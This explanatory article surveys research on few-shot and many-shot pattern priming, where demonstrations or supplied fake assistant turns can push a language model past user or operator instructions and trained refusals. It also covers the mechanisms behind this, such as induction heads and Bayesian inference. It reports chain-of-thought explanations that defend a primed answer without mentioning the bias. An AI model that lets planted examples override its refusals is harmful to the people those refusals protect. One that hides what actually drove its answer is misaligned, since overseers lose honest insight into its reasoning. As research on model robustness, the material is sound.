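# Few-shot pattern priming: how examples in a prompt can override a language model's restrictions

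## What is pattern priming, and what restrictions can it run up against?

Pattern priming is the use of worked examples in a prompt to make a language model more likely to answer the way the examples do. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it writes. If a prompt contains five questions, each answered in French, the answer to a sixth will probably be in French too. People mostly do this on purpose and with good results, because a handful of examples can convey a format or style faster than a paragraph of instructions. It becomes a problem when the examples break a rule that also applies to the answer, such as an instruction elsewhere in the prompt or the model's training to refuse certain requests, because models sometimes follow the examples anyway.

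### Next-token prediction and learning from the prompt

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on this prediction task alone, using a huge body of text, in a stage called pre-training. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes those probabilities. Chatbots still work this way. The main point of Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, is that all these models continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they were trained to chat.

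Instructions work through the same probabilities. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, gave an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, unfinished sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray" and measured the probabilities it gave certain next words. Across 870 word pairs, the natural word ("mouse" in this example) had an average probability of 18%. When they first told the model to read one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", the natural word's average fell to 2% and the substitute's rose from 0% to 59%. This one-sentence instruction changed the probabilities without changing the model's weights, and other text in the prompt, including demonstrations, can change them too.

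A demonstration (also "example" or "shot") is one input paired with an answer, placed before the real question. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made demonstrations famous in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave the name in-context learning to a practice they credited to work from the year before, in which the model receives an instruction, some demonstrations or both, and completes a further instance by predicting what comes next. They called the setting zero-shot with no demonstrations, one-shot with one and few-shot with, typically, 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

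The limit of about 100 came from the context window, the most text a model can process at once. GPT-3's held 2,048 tokens. By the mid-2020s, context windows held hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens, enough for many-shot prompts, which contain dozens to thousands of demonstrations.

A model may pick up a different pattern from demonstrations than their author intended. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes simple tasks in which the demonstrated answers were all the same, or ran in a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, while the correct answer to the test question broke the pattern. The 7-billion-weight OLMo3 model tended to continue the pattern instead of doing the task, and its accuracy on letter counting stayed near 0% throughout pre-training. The 32-billion-weight model did the task more often, though it could lapse suddenly. These tasks didn't test whether a pattern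 can override a restriction, because the models were given no rule to disobey.

A model fresh from pre-training may well continue a question with more questions, so developers add post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The methods include supervised fine-tuning (more training, on sample answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (which uses people's ratings as a reward signal) and direct preference optimisation (which trains on pairs of answers, one preferable to the other). Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, describe the aim as a stable assistant persona that holds regardless of context. They also point out that the openness to context that lets a model adapt to its user also lets a misleading context change its behaviour. Post-training therefore has to make the model less susceptible to misleading contexts without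 ruining its ability to adapt.

### How a conversation becomes one text

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. Software joins the messages end to end and inserts control tokens that mark the structure. Each message has a role, usually system (directives on how the model should act, normally at the start), user or assistant. The markers can differ even between chat models built on the same base model. Hugging Face shows the formats of two that are based on Mistral-7B. One puts markers around the user's messages but not the assistant's answers, and the other puts a role marker before every message. For many models, the software also ends the sequence with a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

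The model's own earlier answers are therefore just more text in the sequence. Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models explains that by default a program sends the full conversation history with each request, and that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. A supplied assistant turn is text that the conversation presents as the model's earlier words, whether or not the model wrote it. In the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) defined the assistant role as text sampled from the language model, but noted that the application always sets the role and the model never does. An application can therefore assign the assistant role to text that no model wrote.

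A model may treat a supplied assistant turn as its own past behaviour, mostly because no token records who wrote it. The turn has the same markers and position as a genuine one, and Anthropic trains its models on this alternation of user and assistant turns. A model might still, in principle, detect an unfamiliar style.

Providers have begun to limit edits to the conversation history. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude Fable 5.1 by default rejects a request if the program has changed earlier parts of the conversation, with enforcement for accounts created from August 31, 2026. The check covers the system prompt, tools and messages that come before a "thinking block", an encrypted record of the model's reasoning that the program sends back with the history. If the developer drops the block, the request goes through. The check keeps the conversation consistent around the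 model's reasoning, which is narrower than verifying who wrote each turn. Some Claude models also reject a prefill, which Anthropic defines as a final assistant message that the model must continue. A prefill differs from a supplied turn, which is a complete answer to an earlier question.

In a harmless example of the conflict, a user writes "answer in English". The conversation then contains five English questions, each followed by a French answer that is labeled as the assistant's but wasn't written by the model. When the user asks another question in English, the model can follow the instruction by answering in English or continue the pattern by answering in French. French would be an understandable choice, because someone reading the transcript for the first time might think the user had changed their mind, since they kept asking questions and never complained.

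### Where the restriction comes from

The restriction in the English/French case is an instruction in the user's message, so the user can withdraw it. An operator (the business or developer that builds a product on the model) could impose the same rule in the system prompt, where it is meant to outrank the user's instructions. Models had to learn this ranking. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of its day to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed that models follow the more privileged instruction when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the company's version of this idea, the "chain of command", as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation.

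A trained refusal doesn't depend on an instruction in the prompt. Post-training builds it into the model's weights, and the content of a request triggers it. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks the model to obey users and developers except where their instructions fall into specific categories that require a refusal or a safe completion (an answer that helps only as far as safety allows). So the model is supposed to maintain a required refusal even when neither the user nor the developer wants it.

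An experiment on whether examples can make a model answer in French is weak evidence about whether they can make it answer dangerous requests. When examples contradict a user's instruction, two parts of the same prompt conflict, and developers may have had little reason to train the model to handle that. To override a trained refusal, examples have to outweigh a tendency that developers instilled deliberately. A model could switch to French after two examples and still refuse dangerous requests after two hundred. It could also keep to a user's format despite contrary examples but have refusals that are easy to override.

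Results on user instructions don't establish how well an operator's instructions hold up. Camassa and Shiller found average instruction-following rates from 1% to 99% across 13 models, but they put the instruction in the user's message and only a generic line about being a helpful assistant in the system prompt, so they did not measure an operator's authority. Where researchers have measured it, the results vary widely. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports how often an operator's line, sent first, wins a conflict, both on its own and inside realistic surrounding text. For Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode off, the line won 48.5% of the time on its own, and realistic text lowered that by about 34 percentage points. For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, also without reasoning, realistic text raised the rate from 7.8% to 21.2%.

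An operator's language rule can also weaken without planted answers. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a system prompt to answer only in French and a user who wrote in English for eight turns. The French share of the output fell from 90% in the first turn to between 81% and 87% afterwards, and 78% of the conversations stayed in French throughout. The user's English may have influenced the model, but nobody had given it examples of English answers, so a broken language rule is not necessarily the result of pattern priming.

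### Other ways of steering a model

Pattern priming differs from several other techniques that can lead a model to break its rules. A direct request to ignore the rules states what the user wants, whereas pattern priming only demonstrates it. Role-play needs no examples, because it gives the model a character or fictional setting in which the rule supposedly does not apply. Gradual escalation starts with harmless questions and proceeds in small steps, often with the model writing every answer itself, while a many-shot prompt shows the finished behaviour from its first example. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effect outlasts the conversation, but pattern priming works only while the demonstrations are in the context window.

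### How researchers measure the effect

For stated instructions, researchers usually measure the instruction-following rate, which is the share of answers that obey the instruction when the demonstrations contradict it. For example, if 35 conversations each contain five French answers and the model then replies in English, as instructed, in 21 of them, the rate is 60%. Camassa and Shiller scored an answer 1 if it followed the instruction and 0 if it followed the pattern. They tested twelve conversation lengths, from 1 to 50 supplied turns, with 35 sets of questions at each length, so every model faced 420 trials per condition. They used language-detection software to score their translation conditions, which resemble the English/French case (the user asks for Russian and the supplied turns are in French, or the reverse).

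An average over all lengths can be misleading. Six of the twelve lengths that Camassa and Shiller used have eight supplied turns or fewer, so a model that always obeys up to eight turns and never afterwards averages 50%. A model that obeys half the time at every length has the same average, but the two would need quite different precautions.

For trained refusals, researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model should refuse but answers instead. A judge, either a person or another model, decides which replies count as answers. If a model gets 200 such requests and the judge marks 30 as answered, the rate is 15%. A higher rate is worse, unlike with the instruction-following rate. The rate depends on which requests the researchers chose and how the judge treats vague or useless replies, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

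Both rates count finished answers, so they miss any shift in probability too small to change the answer. Suppose the software always picks the most probable token, as in Camassa and Shiller's main runs. The probability of a French answer's first word could rise from 1% to 40% while the English alternative stays at 50%, and the instruction-following rate would not change. A slightly larger rise, enough to put the French word ahead, would change the answer.

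Negative log-likelihood picks up this hidden movement. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer: −ln *p*. Lower means more likely. With the percentages from the unfinished sentences above, a word at 2% has a negative log-likelihood of 3.91, a word at 18% has 1.71 and a word at 59% has 0.53. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, so the logarithms add up:

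−ln *P*(answer) = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₖ)

An answer of three tokens at 50% each has a probability of 12.5% and a negative log-likelihood of 2.08. Because the measure changes smoothly, researchers can use it to chart how the effect grows with the number of examples, even while the model's visible answers stay the same. But researchers must fix the answer in advance, so the measure can miss cases where the model gives that exact French sentence a low probability and still replies in French with different wording.

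## What does a model learn from examples: the correct answers, or only their form?

The five French answers in the English/French example show which language to use, that each question gets one answer, roughly how long that answer should be, and what sort of question to expect. If the answers are correct, they also convey some facts. A model could learn any of these without the others. To separate them, researchers have mostly used classification tasks, where the model chooses from a short list of answers called labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. These tasks make it easy to change only one aspect of an example, for instance by replacing the label and keeping the review.

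### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Their prompts normally held 16 examples. They compared examples that had correct labels with examples whose labels were drawn at random from the task's list, so a review that praised a film might be labelled "negative". Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. This is a much smaller drop than would be expected if the models had been learning the task from the pairs.

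Most of the benefit evidently didn't come from correct labels, so the researchers changed other aspects of the examples one at a time. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label from the text. The researchers also tested each model in reverse, giving it the label and measuring the probability it assigned to the text. In that test, the random words lowered scores by 0 to 2 points, which makes sense because a model that doesn't have to produce a label benefits less from seeing the possible labels. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.

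The pairing format mattered as well. A list of texts without labels, or of labels without texts, did about as badly as no examples, or worse. But one model, MetaICL, kept 95% of its gain in classification and 82% in multiple choice when the examples were random sentences with random labels from the right list. (Its developers had given it extra training in learning from examples, and Min and colleagues suspected that this training had taught it to rely on the simplest features.)

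Their explanation is that the models had already learned these tasks in pre-training. A model trained on millions of reviews already associates praise with the word "positive", and the examples mainly indicate that the task is to sort reviews.

Some results differed from the averages. On a set of financial phrases, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. The experiments also used the base version of GPT-3, without the post-training that today's chat models receive, and every task came with a predefined set of possible answers.

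### Mismatched answers to open questions

Open-ended questions give a different result. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) gave two base models three question-and-answer pairs and had GPT-4 score the models' replies to new questions from 1 to 10. They then removed or rearranged parts of the pairs.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
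|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Each answer moved to a neighbouring question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Showing answers without their questions worked almost as well as showing complete pairs, so with three examples nearly all of the benefit came from seeing what a good answer looks like. But moving each answer to a neighbouring question made both models perform worse than they did with no examples, even though the prompt contained the same text, rearranged.

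A mismatch matters here but hardly matters for film reviews, where a random choice between two labels is right half the time and even a wrong label is the kind of answer the task calls for. Shifted answers are consistently off-topic, such as a history essay under a question about code, so a model that continues the pattern will go off-topic too. With six examples instead of three, Llama's score rose to 7.81 for correct pairs and fell to 2.13 for shifted ones. Mistral's score for shifted answers rose slightly instead, to 5.59.

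The models also copied the structure of the conversation. Each original example had only one question and one answer. When the researchers extended the examples to two rounds, Llama's score on follow-up questions rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

### Flipped labels

Flipped labels give a model an alternative rule to learn, which random labels don't. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) labelled every positive review in the prompt "negative" and every negative review "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the flipped rule would score below the 50% expected from guessing. Small models kept labelling reviews normally, but the largest models followed the flipped labels often enough to score below 50%.

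They also consistently replaced each label with an unrelated word, such as "foo" or "bar", so that a model could do the task only by learning which inputs went with which word. Larger models were again better at this. Instruction tuning, which is post-training on examples of following instructions, improved the models' ability to learn new pairings, but it increased their reliance on the usual meanings of words even more. Tuned models were therefore less likely than their base versions to accept flipped labels.

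A little probability shows how the flipped-label and random-label results can both be right. Suppose a model considers two possibilities for a task with two labels: the labels have their usual meanings, or someone has swapped them. Suppose it also expects nine examples in ten to fit whichever possibility is true. Each swapped example then multiplies the odds of "swapped" by 9, and each normal example divides them by 9:

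odds of "swapped" = starting odds × 9^(*s* − *u*)

Here *s* is the number of swapped examples and *u* the number with the usual label. If the starting odds are a million to one against the labels being swapped, seven swapped examples in a row are enough to make a swap more likely than not. With 16 random labels, *s* and *u* mostly cancel out. The usual meanings remain more likely unless at least 12 of the 16 labels are swapped, which happens in about 4% of random draws.

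A small model may need more swapped examples because it gets less information out of each pairing. In the same formula, if each swapped example multiplied the odds by only 1.5, the model would need 35 of them. The formula is an illustration, and real models needn't compute anything like it, although Min and colleagues cite a theoretical account of in-context learning as this kind of inference.

In a further experiment, Min and colleagues made every label wrong, which in a two-label task is the same as flipping the labels. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice but lost nearly 10% of its performance in classification. These models have 774 million and 6 billion weights, so the limited effect of wrong labels is about what Wei and colleagues would predict for small models. Min and colleagues also acknowledge later work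 by Kim and colleagues (2022), who found that reversed labels substantially lowered performance in classification, so it is too strong to say that labels don't matter.

### Frequent and recent answers

The frequency and position of labels can influence even a model that ignores which label goes with which text. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to label others. When most of the examples were positive, the model strongly favoured "positive". It also favoured whichever label came last, and this bias could outweigh the first. When three positive examples were followed by one negative, the model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time.

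On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. The researchers traced drops of this kind to the model repeating the one answer it had seen.

The same thing happened when the model completed factual statements and could give any answer. After four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although only 24.7% should have. The excess was about 8 percentage points for each of the first two examples, 14 for the third and 16 for the fourth. Some of the model's preferences came from pre-training rather than from the examples. In the 14-topic task, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although both were equally common among the test questions.

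Zhao, Wallace and colleagues measured the bias by asking the model to label a review consisting of "N/A". That text gives no reason to prefer either label, so an unbiased model would split its probability evenly. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". If the model rates a real review 55% positive and 45% negative, the corrected scores are 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for "positive" and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The success of such a simple correction suggests that much of the examples' influence was a push towards certain answers, whatever the question.

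Later examples count for more, so the order of examples matters. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues raised accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4% just by reordering four examples. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes (*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, 2021). Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance. Most of the bad orders failed because the model gave one label far too often.

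A good order of examples for one model did not predict a good order for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-weight version. The correction for label bias raised accuracy but left a lot of variation between orders, so a fixed bias towards one label can't fully explain that variation.

Accuracy varies much less in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on open models of up to 27 billion weights and on GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when they reordered the same examples and 2.3 when they replaced the examples. At that spread, the best and worst of ten orders would typically differ by about six points, compared with 39 points between GPT-3's best and worst.

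Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to remove the effect. Two small models that DeepSeek trained on output from its reasoning model R1 had the largest spreads in accuracy across orders, 3.6 and 2.9 points. But Li and colleagues didn't test any full-sized frontier model, and they measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, not obedience to a rule.

The choice of label matters even when the prompt contains only one example. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, gave small instruction-tuned models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. For most of the models, performance depended significantly on the label of that one example.

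### A pattern that the reasoning doesn't mention

In these experiments the model gave only an answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) had models explain their reasoning before answering, a practice called chain-of-thought prompting. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

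In one test, researchers reordered the options in the demonstrations so that the correct answer was always "(A)". Each example still gave the right answer, with reasoning that supported it. Only the pattern of letters was new, and it had no bearing on how to solve the problems. When the correct answer to a test question was a different letter, the models chose "(A)" more often than they had after ordinary examples, and their accuracy fell.

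Their written reasoning gave no hint of this. A model would produce an argument for option (A) on its merits, sometimes a plausible one. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, across the kinds of bias that they tested, and only one mentioned the bias. (The paper's best-known figure, a drop in accuracy of up to 36 points, belongs to a different test, in which the user suggested a wrong answer.)

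The experiment shows that even a simple pattern in the examples can compete with the content of a question. The demonstrations contained good reasoning, and the models wrote explanations of the same kind. On some questions they also copied the answer letter from the demonstrations, and their explanations defended it. Someone who read only the explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the examples had influenced the answer.

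Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, mention such influences somewhat more often. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice prompts. One was a visual mark beside the correct option in the examples. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both rates are far higher than one in 426 but still below half. Both models are now well over a year old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

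### One wrong example

So far, most or all of the examples have followed the same pattern. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested what happens when a single example contradicts the others. They chose two tasks that a model can't do from prior knowledge. In one, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to infer which from examples like "8 ? 6 = 14" before it solves a new problem. In the other, it learns invented words, such as "zandolex" for purple. The researchers corrupted one example, for instance by putting "7 ? 2 = 5" among examples of addition.

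One incorrect example in an otherwise correct set lowered the models' accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58, although a sensible person would treat that example as a mistake. The models were two from the Qwen3 family and two from Llama 3, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Their accuracy still fell when seven of the eight examples were correct. The size of the drop also depended on the position of the incorrect example.

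When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the models had usually copied the corrupted example's operation. Qwen3-4B did so in 81% of these cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 71%. Even if every error had come from picking one of the two wrong operations at random, the figure would have been about half. The Qwen3 models were running in thinking mode, with room for up to 2,048 tokens. Qwen3-4B had answered 99% to 100% of these problems correctly when all the examples agreed, so it was able to do the task.

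Jiao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect the correct and corrupted rules from the models' internal activity, and found signs of both from the early and middle layers onwards. The models became confident in a particular answer only in the late layers, where the corrupted rule gained probability at the correct rule's expense. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, recovered some of the loss. The largest relative improvement was 11%, for Llama-3.2-3B, while Qwen3-4B never gained more than 2%. Switching off random heads made every model worse. The chosen heads contribute to the problem, but they account for a modest part of it.

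Wrong examples do more harm here than in the random-label experiments, where half the examples or more could be wrong with little loss of accuracy. A model can label a film review without any examples, so it can ignore bad ones. Here it has to learn what "?" or "zandolex" means from the examples, so each one affects its answers, including the wrong one. All four models are small, though, and a frontier model might not lose 16 points.

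### When examples make a capable model worse

If a model already knows the task, examples may add little and still introduce their biases. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight examples. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed articles and false matches, averaged over the four topics.

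| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Llama 3.3 70B scored highest of all without examples and did worse with any number of them. Llama 4 Scout also did best with none. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B needed one example to do the task properly, which suggests that the example supplied the form of the answer and not knowledge of the topics. For Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, the gains from examples were too small to distinguish from chance.

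The authors propose that a few examples make the 70-billion-weight model reason about the examples instead of simply answering. They didn't test this, and label bias is a simpler possible explanation. One, two or three examples can't show all four topics, and the authors sorted the examples by topic, so the same topic may always have come last. GPT-3 made errors under both of these conditions in 2021.

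There is also a problem with the measurements. Dwivedi and Soni's first program for reading the answers failed on up to 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies, which they attribute to long-winded answers. But the code printed in the paper would have found the topic in their own sample of a failed reply, and that sample is longer than the 20 tokens they allowed. Something else must have gone wrong, and it may have affected the corrected scores too. With one dataset and one fixed pool of examples, the study supports little more than testing a prompt without examples before adding any.

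### Which patterns should be easy to prime

A model should need the fewest examples to pick up a pattern that it can continue without working out how the answers relate to the questions. Such patterns include always answering with the same letter, repeating a label, using a particular language and keeping a fixed layout. In the English/French case, every example answer is in French whatever the question, so a handful of examples may be enough. The most recent answers should have the most influence, so if the last two went back to English, they should weaken the pattern more than two earlier English answers would.

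A model should need more evidence to learn a rule that connects answers to questions, especially if the rule contradicts what it learned in training. To learn "Answer in French if the question is about food, and otherwise in English", it would need examples of both kinds, and it might pick up that some answers are in French well before it learns which. Reversed sentiment labels are harder still, because the model has to act against the ordinary meaning of the words.

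A model can learn a new rule from only a few examples. Qwen3-4B learned what "zandolex" meant from four, since it only had to find the invented word earlier in the prompt and copy the colour that followed it. Transformers are good at this kind of lookup, partly because of components called induction heads. Models need more examples when they have a strong habit to overcome and no answer to copy.

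Refusing is a strong trained habit, so a model might adopt the layout and tone of the example answers before it stops refusing, if it ever does. A reply in the same format as the examples therefore doesn't prove that they have overridden the restriction, and experiments have to score format and refusal separately.

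## How does a transformer come to continue a pattern?

Most of the experiments so far compared prompts with answers, so they don't establish what happens inside the model. Researchers have proposed four explanations. A model might copy what followed similar text earlier in the prompt, infer what kind of document it is continuing, condense the examples into an internal summary of the task, or change its computation in a way that amounts to a little extra training. More than one explanation can be true, because some describe the parts of the model involved and others describe what those parts accomplish.

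Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the prompt and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

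Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a function called softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The head then multiplies each value by its weight, sums the products and writes the result into the current position's vector. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight.

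### Copying what came next

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If the text so far is "red lamp blue chair red", with one token per word, the head finds the first "red" and copies "lamp" as its prediction for the next token.

1. In an early layer, a different head, called a previous-token head, adds to each position a record of the token before it. The vector at "lamp" now contains "comes after *red*", and the vector at "chair" contains "comes after *blue*".
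2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the final "red" that matches the record "comes after *red*". It therefore attends to "lamp".
3. The head copies "lamp" into the final position, which raises the logit of "lamp" as the next token.

The induction head follows the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that when token A appears again, it predicts the token B that followed A earlier. This works for any two tokens, even if they never appeared together in training. The mechanism needs two layers because the induction head uses the output of the previous-token head.

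Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in negative log-likelihood, and the higher figure corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in probability. The rise came early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, as induction heads formed. One-layer models showed this rise only when the researchers altered the design so that a single layer could match on the preceding token. In small models with attention but no MLPs, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

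Induction heads also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" before the first "Mrs Potter". Once the heads had formed, the model gave "Potter" a lower probability there than before, because the two earlier examples, though not written for this purpose, primed it to predict "Dursley" again.

Literal copying can't produce a French answer to a new question, so the argument depends on heads that match more loosely, finding a similar token and copying something related to what followed it. Olsson and colleagues found such heads in a 13-billion-parameter model. One lined up the words of a sentence with their translations in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is a fruit or an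 animal. This head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. Both heads also passed the basic test of copying repeated random tokens.

In the English/French case, such a head could match the start of the new assistant turn with the starts of the earlier ones, and so favour French opening words. This is a guess. For large models, the researchers had only correlations and examples of individual heads, and they had not switched heads off to see the effect.

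### Copying wrong answers

Copying is easier to detect when the examples are wrong and the model could have done the task without them. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models up to 40 text-classification examples with consistently swapped labels. They read the model's provisional answer at each layer with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into probabilities as if it came from the last layer.

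In GPT-J, correct and swapped labels gave similar accuracy until about layer 13. After that, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with swapped ones. When the researchers removed the effect of every layer after the 16th, average accuracy with swapped labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Other models showed the same tendency, but the gain was under 3 points for GPT2-XL and under 1 point for GPT-NeoX, which is within the margin of error.

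The researchers traced part of the harm to "false induction heads" in the late layers. In a toy task, the examples labelled vegetables "sport". When the model reached the word "beet", one such head attended to the "sport" labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" and raised the probability of "sport". On average across 14 datasets, removing the five strongest of these heads from GPT-J, about 1% of the model's heads, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with swapped labels. Removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers had picked the heads using only the toy task, so the same heads evidently copy labels in many tasks.

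More than 60% of the gap remained. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components, or that setting a head's output to zero itself does damage. In newer models, Jiao and colleagues also saw the corrupted rule gain influence late. Neither experiment involved refusals, so they don't show whether a refusal is also intact halfway through and lost only later.

### Inferring the kind of text

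Induction heads are a mechanism for continuing patterns. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked why training on next-token prediction would lead a model to learn from examples. They proposed that it does so because documents are consistent. A biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model can predict the next token better if it infers that it is reading biographies. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the same inference leads to "Polish" after "Marie Curie was".

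Formally, the model averages over the kinds of text it might be continuing, and the examples change the weights in that average:

*P*(answer | prompt) = Σ *P*(answer | kind, prompt) × *P*(kind | prompt)

For pattern priming, suppose there are only two kinds of conversation. In one, the assistant continues the pattern shown. In the other, it behaves as it normally would. Let the odds be 1 to 999 in favour of the pattern before any examples, and let each example be four times likelier if the assistant is continuing the pattern. After *n* examples:

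odds = 4ⁿ / 999, and probability = odds / (1 + odds)

Three examples give odds of 64 to 999, a probability of about 6%. Five give 1,024 to 999, or 51%, and eight give 65,536 to 999, or 98%. Every example multiplies the odds by four, but nearly all the change in probability happens between the third example and the eighth. Someone who saw no effect with three examples could easily conclude, wrongly, that examples don't affect the model.

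The sum assumes that the examples are independent, meaning that each provides as much new evidence as the one before. Real demonstrations often come from one source and follow one template. If a conversation contains ten French answers because somebody pasted in a phrasebook, the eleventh is no surprise and should hardly count. A simple way to allow for this is to replace *n* in the exponent with its square root:

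| Examples | Probability if independent | Probability with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 6% | 1% |
| 5 | 51% | 2% |
| 8 | 98% | 5% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Both columns have the same starting odds and the same effect from the first example, but reaching even odds takes five examples in one and 25 in the other. An estimate of this number that assumes independence can therefore be badly wrong.

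Treating the examples as independent also leaves out the effect of their order, since multiplication gives the same result in any order. In the tasks that Jiao and colleagues used, each example carried equal evidence for the rule. If each example changed the odds by a factor of four, seven correct examples and one corrupted one would give odds of 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, in favour of the correct rule over the corrupted one, wherever the corrupted example appeared. But the drops in accuracy they found varied with its position.

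Xie and colleagues' proof concerns an idealised predictor and documents generated by hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. Examples joined into a prompt make an unusual document, because biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof therefore treats the separators between examples, such as line breaks, as approximate fresh starts, with a limited error for each, rather than simply assuming that the examples are independent. As the number of examples grows without limit, the predictor's accuracy approaches the best possible, provided that the kind of text existed in pre-training and that each example reveals more about it than the unusual format obscures.

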